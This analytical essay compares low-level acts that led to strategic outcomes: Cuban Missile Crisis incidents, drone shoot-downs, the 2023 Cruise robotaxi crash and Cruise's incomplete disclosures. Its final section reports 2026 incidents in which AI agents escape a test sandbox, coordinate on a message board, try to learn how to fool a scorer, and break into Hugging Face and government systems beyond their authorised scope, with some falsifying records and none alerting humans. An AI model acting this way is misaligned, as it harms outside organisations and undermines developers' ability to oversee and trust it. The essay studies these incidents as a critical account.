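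Plokhy calls the shoot-down a key factor in Khrushchev's decision and says that it also drove Kennedy to offer the secret deal. The claim about Khrushchev is plausible, but the one about Kennedy is weaker, because the tapes show him defending a missile trade hours before he heard about Anderson. He said the trade would look very fair to "any other rational man". According to Hastings, Khrushchev had admitted to the Presidium several days earlier that the missiles would almost certainly have to go. The two leaders would therefore probably have reached much the same bargain without the shoot-down, perhaps some days later. But a few more days like that one could have brought another incident, so ending the crisis even slightly sooner may have been valuable.

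### The U-2 over Siberia

The second act was a mistake by Major Charles Maultsby, who had flown from Alaska towards the North Pole to sample the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights apparently disoriented him, and he flew more than 300 miles into Soviet airspace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him but could not climb to his altitude. The US Air Force sent two F-102 fighters to escort him home. Because of the alert, they carried nuclear air-to-air missiles in place of their usual weapons.

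Neither government had intended any of this. The flight was routine, and nobody had thought to cancel it. Soviet radar operators could see only an American aircraft heading inland at the height of the crisis. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that it could easily have passed for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy joked that there was always "some son-of-a-bitch who doesn't get the word". He decided to keep the incident secret unless the Soviets announced it, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962).

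Maultsby landed safely in Alaska with no fuel left. He had made no important decisions. The F-102 pilots probably came closest to making a strategic one, because if they had met the Soviet fighters, they could have defended Maultsby only with nuclear weapons.

### What happened on B-59

The third act made Vasily Arkhipov famous. In the popular version, American destroyers were dropping depth charges to force B-59, a Soviet submarine near the blockade line, to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Two of the submarine's officers wanted to fire the torpedo, and Arkhipov, a third, refused to agree. When the story became widely known in 2002, Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" (carried in Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*).

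Some facts about B-59 are not in dispute. It carried a nuclear torpedo, and it surfaced on the night of the 27th because its batteries were flat. American planes then flew low over it, shone searchlights and fired their guns near it. The crew had suffered for days. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov (1997) describes temperatures of 50°C and above, fainting sailors, and such poor contact with headquarters that the officers followed the crisis through snatches of American radio.

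The accounts part ways over what the captain, Valentin Savitsky, did next. The National Security Archive (2022) sets out the evidence:

- Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on the conning tower with Savitsky. He said that the searchlights blinded the captain, who could give no orders at all until he could see again, and that by then the planes were plainly firing past the boat. He did not mention any order to prepare the nuclear torpedo, or any part he had played himself.
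- Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team, said that Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Orlov was aboard but not on the tower.
- Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the torpedo, but a signalman and his equipment were blocking the ladder. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called him back and calmed him down.

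Two more of B-59's officers later supported the claim that Savitsky gave the order, but they were not on the tower either. Arkhipov is the only person known to have described the scene from there, and he had reason to hold back because he thought press reports about the torpedo were part of a plot to disgrace the Soviet armed forces. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 also does not mention the incident. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that the commanders were hiding it, but they could equally have left it out because there was little to hide.

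Savitsky probably panicked for a moment, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. The evidence for a formal vote among three officers is much weaker. According to Ketov, there was no vote, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, partly because a ladder was blocked.

Arkhipov said that once the submarine had made an emergency dive, nobody would have asked whether the planes had been shooting at it or around it. "That is war," he said. His instructions allowed a captain to use conventional weapons without an order if someone attacked his submarine, so the decision depended on how Savitsky interpreted a few seconds of gunfire. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that conditions like these may have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once during the crisis. If Arkhipov did stop a launch, he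 is the best example in these cases of a subordinate who helped by preventing something, though such successes are hard to prove.

### What leaders can absorb

Kennedy did not respond militarily to Anderson's death, and Khrushchev's only response to Maultsby's flight was a complaint in a letter. Either incident might have started a war under other leaders or a tighter timetable. A low-level act leads to war only if leaders cannot or will not let it pass.

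Leaders need time to take in a low-level act, and the Americans' plans left them almost none. If the decision had been McNamara's on the 27th and he had followed the plan of the 23rd, aircraft could have hit a Soviet crew before anyone in Moscow knew that Grechko had disobeyed. The White House seems to have learned from this. Its revised plan of 8 November for the loss of a surveillance plane included the option of sending Khrushchev a message and delaying the attack until he answered, according to the White House's *Memorandum for the NSC Executive Committee* (1962).

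The size of the loss also mattered. Kennedy could bear one dead pilot politically, but perhaps not a second. A nuclear torpedo fired at an American task group would have killed hundreds or thousands of sailors and given him proof that the Soviets had used a nuclear weapon first. Moscow could truthfully have explained that a blinded captain had acted on his own, but Kennedy could hardly have relied on that explanation.

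### When the loss is a machine

The loss of a drone should be easier to accept without retaliating, because no pilot is killed. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone, during high tension over the nuclear agreement that President Trump had abandoned. The United States prepared air strikes. Trump said he called them off about ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that they might kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He also said he found it hard to believe that Iran's leaders had meant to shoot it down, and suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had fired. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, however, had claimed the shot as a deliberate warning. Trump was offering Iran an excuse it had not asked for, which is another way to respond without retaliating.

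The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that because the Global Hawk was a drone, its destruction did not start a wider war. This is probably part of the reason. Six months later a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq, and within about a week Trump had ordered air strikes on an Iranian-backed militia and then the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. The president and the adversary were the same, but too much else had happened in between, including an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad, for the comparison to isolate the effect of one death.

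In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran an experiment using nearly identical wargames. After the same shoot-down, some groups learned that they had lost a drone and others that they had lost a manned aircraft. As he explains in War on the Rocks, the groups that had lost a drone escalated less, a pattern he calls "remote-controlled restraint". Players don't face angry voters or have to write to a pilot's widow, as Kennedy did after Anderson's death, so the difference may be larger in a real crisis.

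But governments also send drones where they would not send pilots, as Lin-Greenberg points out in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. The overall risk of a wider conflict can therefore rise even if each shoot-down is less likely to start one. Suppose 10 manned aircraft are shot down, and each shoot-down has a 4 percent chance of starting a wider conflict. If drones halve that chance but triple the number of shoot-downs, the expected number of conflicts rises from 0.4 to 0.6. These figures are invented, and nobody has good data on the real ones.

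American officials were already planning to use drones over Cuba in October 1962, according to the National Security Archive. If Grechko had shot down one of those, Kennedy would have faced less pressure to retaliate. Khrushchev might also have been less frightened and slower to settle.

### When the machine does the killing

The restraint in Lin-Greenberg's games depends on nobody having died. A weapon that fires by mistake and kills people on the other side is a different problem. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a wargame built around such an accident. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts face a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and the players advise the president on how to respond and when a new AI-enabled weapon may fire. The president uses the weapon whatever they advise. It misfires and kills Chinese militiamen, and the players must choose what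 to do next.

The game was designed to compare human experts with language models, so it does not directly test whether people forgive a machine more readily than a soldier. The players also advise the side whose weapon misfired. Their choices can show how a government handles its own accident, but not whether Beijing would believe it was an accident.

Alexis Johnson thought the shot at Anderson was deliberate because trained Russian crews did not fire without orders. An autonomous launcher would weaken that inference, since software is known to fail, and would give a government that did mean to fire an excuse. A test would need players whose side had been fired on, with some told that an officer had fired and others that a machine had. Lin-Greenberg's method would suit this test well.

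## The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. It belonged to Cruise, a company largely owned by the carmaker General Motors (GM). Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permission to run cars without a driver, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis altogether. Both changes count as strategic outcomes for a company. California suspended the permission partly because of the crash and partly because Cruise's staff had failed to tell officials about the dragging. GM's decision probably had more to do with money than with either of these.

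### Why the car moved again

In January 2024 Cruise (2024) published two reviews it had commissioned, one by the engineering firm Exponent on the crash and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with officials. According to Exponent, the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at about 9.29pm. A woman crossing the road ahead against the signal walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

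Cruise's software's response to a collision was based on an estimate of how badly someone was likely to be hurt. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a serious collision, but pull over into the outermost lane after a milder one. The estimate depended partly on where the car had made contact, and the software rated this collision as less serious because it placed the contact at the side of the car rather than the front.

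The software determined the point of contact from where the car's laser sensors had last detected the woman. She lay so low in front of the car that they could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side collision and began to pull the car over.

Even then the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify it as a place to stop. The car would probably have stayed still if either the woman's position or the map had been correct. The software had also stopped reliably identifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did next. After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person.

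The car stopped because the woman's body made its wheels turn at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. One of its side cameras had her legs in view the whole time.

Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault in the usual sense. The car followed its instructions, but it had misclassified the crash as a side collision. Engineers had decided long before that a Cruise car should pull over after a side collision. The rule had a sensible purpose, since a stationary robotaxi can block a street, and Cruise's cars had already angered the city by getting in the way of emergency crews. But Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. A corporal can also suspect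 that a rule does not fit the case in front of him, but Cruise's engineers had given the car no way to do this.

Contractors in Arizona monitored the fleet by video. According to Fortune (2024), the car had already begun to pull over by the time they received a three-second clip of the collision. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car should have needed their approval before it moved again. An hourly worker 700 miles away would then have had to make a decision rather like Corporal Hernandez's.

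Koopman also thinks the car could have avoided hitting the woman. Exponent calculated that to do so, it had to start braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It sent the command to brake about half a second too late. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, in view of the robotaxi's cameras. If the robotaxi had braked then, it would have had about two seconds to spare. Exponent wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even in that case, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. Its comparison with human drivers is more convincing. They usually need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and about another second to stop, so most would have hit her too.

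### From one car to the fleet

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit to serve the public and its separate permit for driverless testing, with no end date (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The car in the crash had been running under the first permit, but in its order the DMV treated that car's behaviour as evidence about every Cruise car. It reasoned that cars under the testing permit might also respond dangerously after an accident involving a pedestrian. Cruise could still test cars in California with a human ready to take over.

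Within days Cruise stopped its driverless service in every other city. In November it recalled its whole driverless fleet of 950 vehicles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The remedy was a software update, which Cruise stated would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

The DMV had good reason to judge Cruise's other cars by this one, because they shared the same software. Its reason was much better than that of the many Iraqis who unfairly took the guards at Abu Ghraib to be typical Americans. A second Cruise car in the same situation would very probably have made the same mistake, which makes this a case of correlated failure. According to Cruise, the crash was the first in more than five million miles in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian. A human driver with that record would deserve some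 trust after one accident, but the record was less reassuring for Cruise because its other cars already had the same flaw and could fail in the same circumstances.

It was unclear how often those circumstances would arise. The mislabelled lane edge was an error in the map of one street. On a correctly mapped street, a car already in the outermost lane would probably have stayed where it was, while a car in an inner lane might have tried to pull over regardless of its map. The flaw also mattered only when the software misjudged where a collision had happened, as it could with someone lying low in front of the car. The DMV could not have known on 24 October how rare that was, so it was reasonable to stop all the cars until Cruise had explained the mistake.

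### What Cruise left out

Some of the lowest-ranking people involved were the first to see signs of the dragging. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and saw blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped. One of the remote workers in Arizona later described seeing and hearing the bumps. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise did not interview the Arizona staff until 10 October. Cruise's senior managers spent the night of the crash focused on news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan.

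At 3.45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in an online chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed the regulators later that day. The people giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and answer any questions. The internet connection kept failing, and nobody pointed out the dragging to the DMV or NHTSA. The DMV wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's staff insisted they had played the full video, and Quinn Emanuel could not determine for certain which video they had used.

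That afternoon San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials watched the full video without interruption. One of them asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it was. The DMV learned of the movement from another agency and received the complete footage on 13 October. Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. It found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead officials, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did find some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. In November 2024, to resolve a criminal charge, Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false record to influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's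 Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission concerns NHTSA, so it does not prove that anyone meant to deceive the DMV, but it makes Quinn Emanuel's conclusion look lenient.

As in the My Lai cover-up, people well above the level of the incident, not the car, withheld what had happened. They could have disclosed it at any time.

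### Fines and departures

The IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, its chief product officer and its head of communications all left. By late January 2024, eleven people who had some part in briefing the regulators had gone, and Cruise had cut its workforce by 24 percent.

None of the three main fines was for the dragging itself. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to settle the criminal charge. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, had accused Cruise of withholding information. Cruise offered it $75,000, and in June 2024 the commission settled on $112,500. The fines total about $2.1 million. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) cites a press report that Cruise paid the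 injured woman over $8 million.

The loss of the permits did far more damage than these fines, which were small for GM. When GM later restructured Cruise, it expected to save more than $1 billion a year, and the fines totaled less than one day of those savings.

### Without the crash, or with a full account of it

Cruise was already in difficulty before October. In August 2023 one of its cars collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger, and the DMV told the company to halve its fleet. The city had asked the utilities commission to make robotaxis meet safety requirements before allowing them to expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). But the commission had approved the expansion, and the DMV had not tried to end the service. Even on 16 October, two weeks after the crash, a Cruise employee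 told colleagues that a DMV official wanted to close the matter before moving on to Cruise's plans for growth. Without the crash, the DMV would very probably not have suspended Cruise that autumn.

The employee's message also helps show the effect of Cruise's silence. By then the DMV had had the full footage for three days and was apparently still willing to discuss expansion. A week later a political consultant warned Cruise that the DMV was furious and did not believe it had seen the full video on 3 October. A highway patrol official had already complained that his side felt "punked". All of this comes second-hand from Cruise's side, but the messages of 16 October have the advantage that their writers did not yet know about the suspension.

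In its order, the DMV listed the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it as separate grounds for suspension. The rule it applied to the car's behaviour requires immediate suspension when public safety demands it, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been completely open. It would probably have got them back much sooner, though, because it had a software fix within about a month. Regaining the regulators' trust was harder. Among other things, the DMV required Cruise to explain why it had not shared the complete data at the start.

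The crash was a cause of the suspension. Cruise's failure to mention the dragging probably made the suspension more likely and certainly made it harder to end, but the omission could do this damage only because the dragging had happened.

### Why GM gave up

GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition, and did not mention the crash. The omission doesn't show that the crash played no part, since a company has little wish to bring up such an episode. But the financial reasons were real. Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 and earned less than $500 million in revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. GM was also scaling back its plans for electric vehicles, according to Reuters'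 *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024).

Most of those losses came before the crash, and GM had put up with them. Before October 2023 Cruise was exploring services in several more American cities and in Japan and Dubai, which suggests that GM was not about to close it. GM could justify the losses as long as Cruise seemed likely to grow, but the suspension removed that prospect for the time being. Meanwhile its main rival, Waymo, was moving into more cities, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. GM might eventually have tired of the expense anyway, though nobody can say when, so the crash and its handling look more like a trigger for the closure than its cause.

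### Waymo's accidents

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has also had serious incidents but stayed in business. In December 2025 it recalled the software in about 3,000 robotaxis after some of them had illegally passed stopped school buses. On 23 January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the collision and that the company had told NHTSA the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation but did not stop the service. In February 2026 investors valued Waymo at $126 billion, and it was providing about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

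Waymo's prompt report probably helped, but the cases also differed in other ways. Waymo's car slowed down before the impact and did not drag the child, so officials had less reason for alarm. Alphabet could also afford to wait longer for a profit than GM, which also had to fund its petrol and electric cars.

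## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack anything outside their test, whereas Cruise's car had followed a rule that its engineers wrote. Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal in June, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic found that its models had breached outside organisations. Both companies paused some of their training, and politicians in Washington and Australia demanded explanations. Neither company appears to have lost any permission to operate.

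### The test and the message board

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that the attack worked. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment without direct internet access. It left out the safeguards it applies to its public products because it wanted to see the most the models could do.

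Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the best outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. OpenAI let them work at its offices for six days. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI states in its technical report that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

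In this test, however, OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. They shared an internal service for installing software, and on 8 July some of them found they could use it to leave each other messages. One agent, stuck on its task, posted a request for ideas that started what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

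Most of the discussion on the message board was about tasks that may have had no solution. Some programs in ExploitGym have a weakness that nobody can use to get at the flag, and the test's creators did not always know which. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent could stop once it solved its task, but if the task was impossible it could keep trying until its computing budget ran out, which took days for some agents.

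Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused systems belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

No human stopped the attack at its height. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

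### What the agents were after

The evidence about motive comes from the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. This text can be incomplete or misleading, but it was available in about 1,300 transcripts.

In July, the usual explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

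Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. An agent with an impossible task had no legitimate attack to show, so it needed a way to deceive the scorer. Many agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

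The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two aims often overlapped. A stronger reason to accept their conclusion is that most of the agents already had the right flag, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms, and so had little need to steal it.

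The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flag. They could have submitted it on the first day and passed, so the attack gained them nothing on the test.

Many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were taking part. A few refused, but of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in. None alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

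Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but the agents gave each other orders. One long-running agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. OpenAI also describes an agent that paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. When another agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, like a soldier mistaking another private for an officer.

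The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information, although the investigators state that this did not affect their conclusions except where noted. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record, apparently as small experiments. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the finer claims about the agents' motives.

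### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop this behaviour before it reached Hugging Face:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the internal software service to pass messages, but the staff on call advised that the test could go on.
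- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it and closed some of the gaps, which also erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The second and third are especially damaging because responders had already connected the alarm to the test in June and found a serious intrusion in July.

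Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI's staff to investigate its agents' activity on its own network. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. On 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was responsible.

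OpenAI believes its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In July it had such monitors on many training runs, but not on these tests. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Both estimates are OpenAI's own, and it had improved the monitor with hindsight, so a monitor running in July might have done worse. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July are better evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the breach, because judging them requires no simulation. If it had kept the tests closed until someone understood the messages, the July attack on Hugging Face would not have happened.

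### The Medicare portal

The Australian case was technically much smaller but caused more trouble with a government. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that operates the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Some of the data was not public, though KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* describes it as non-sensitive.

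Documents that became public on 23 November show long delays in reporting the access, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had noticed the access by 12 August and published its long report on Hugging Face two weeks later. It did not tell Services Australia about the portal until 10 September, 83 days after the access, in an email to a generic inbox. The Australian authorities then took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

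Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*, 24 September 2026). On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, came to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee on AI. Its chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

Kwon apologised and did not defend the delay. He said OpenAI had wanted to establish more facts first, and that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical staff instead of ministers. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he confirmed that agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had done things nobody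 intended. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more incidents.

Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing a breach it could have kept quiet, whereas Cruise left out the dragging when it briefed officials already investigating the crash. Kwon's answer also suggests that the known cases are an undercount, since most of them came to light because a company searched its own records and reported what it found.

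By October OpenAI was reporting breaches faster. It told the government of New South Wales about another one within 48 hours, and Kwon credited the speed to new alarms that go off when a model in training uses the internet in ways it should not.

### Anthropic's breaches

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests had been misconfigured. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

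If the configuration was at fault, the people who set up Anthropic's tests are more to blame than those who built OpenAI's sandbox, which the agents had to break out of. But the models still breached real organisations. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee in Sydney that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face incident and found no breaches of Australian government websites.

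### The pauses

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI used the time to strengthen the security of its research systems, and acknowledged significant costs and delays. It gave two reasons for the stricter safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and the abilities of Astra, its next model. The incident probably determined when the pause happened, but Astra's skill at hacking might have forced a similar step anyway, perhaps a few weeks later.

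Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its own breaches are the most likely cause. OpenAI's disclosure probably sped up the decision by giving every other developer a reason to look for similar behaviour.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping most work in which its most capable models used tools. News reports gave different reasons. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent in training that got past limits on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. In both accounts the agents' behaviour caused the pause, but Hugging Face was at most part of the background.

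OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in the company's own tests. That would have been a good reason to hold it back even if no agent had entered an outside system. The earlier breaches may have made managers less willing to take the risk, but there is no direct evidence of this.

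### The inquiries and the accord

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The confirmation followed a summer of breaches, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The disclosure therefore did not cause the investigation, though it may have given the agency more to ask about.

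The hearing in Sydney was only partly a result of the Medicare breach. The committee was studying the effects of AI on Australia in general, and in the same round of hearings it heard musicians and media organisations complain about copyright. Parliament would probably have questioned AI companies at some point anyway. But the breach, and above all the delay in reporting it, explains why OpenAI faced such hostile questions that day.

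On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The recent, embarrassing breaches probably hastened the accord by making such promises more useful to both sides, but worry about the models' growing abilities would also have been a reason for it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

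OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when to start again. California suspended Cruise's permits, but OpenAI needed no comparable permit to train or test its models, so officials had none to withdraw.

Australia's response to the Medicare breach may come closest to a strategic outcome. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans an AI safety law for 2027, according to Information Age. It has also considered requiring companies to report security incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. A separate question it has considered is whether the breach broke existing Australian law. A duty to report would change how AI companies may operate, and the 83 days are an obvious argument for one. However, there will be no strategic outcome until a law passes.

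The Australian breach drew more attention than the one at Hugging Face, though it was technically less serious. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents took over parts of the company's infrastructure. In Australia, an agent read some statistics, in a breach that Kwon called "not super-sophisticated". But the Australian victim was a government, which could summon the company behind the agent and write laws. Nicola Calipari's death also drew attention because of who he was.

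### Agents, test or company

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an outlier, the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" that included impossible tasks, agents that would not give up, and messages that drew them away from their goals. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, had failed as much as security had. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on early warnings.

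It was not rare for agents to go beyond their limits to finish a task, so the description of the attack as an outlier is hard to accept, though its use of hundreds of agents working together may have been unusual. On 8 May, two months before the attack, an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task tried to break through its limits because it could not open some files. A few days later, another left a note asking other agents for missing data. Neither was taking a hacking test. An agent entered the Medicare portal in June, and by October OpenAI had more than 100 organisations to notify.

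Nearly all the agents that had spent time on the message board joined the attack, which suggests a common cause in their training or situation. By contrast, very few platoons in Iraq committed a crime like the one at Mahmudiyah. Tens of thousands of agents stayed out, but most had probably never seen the board, so this is not evidence of restraint. There is still a case for blaming the agents, since many recognised that the attack was wrong and a few refused to join it.

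OpenAI found part of that cause in its own training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's scoring also unintentionally encouraged attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system, which became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

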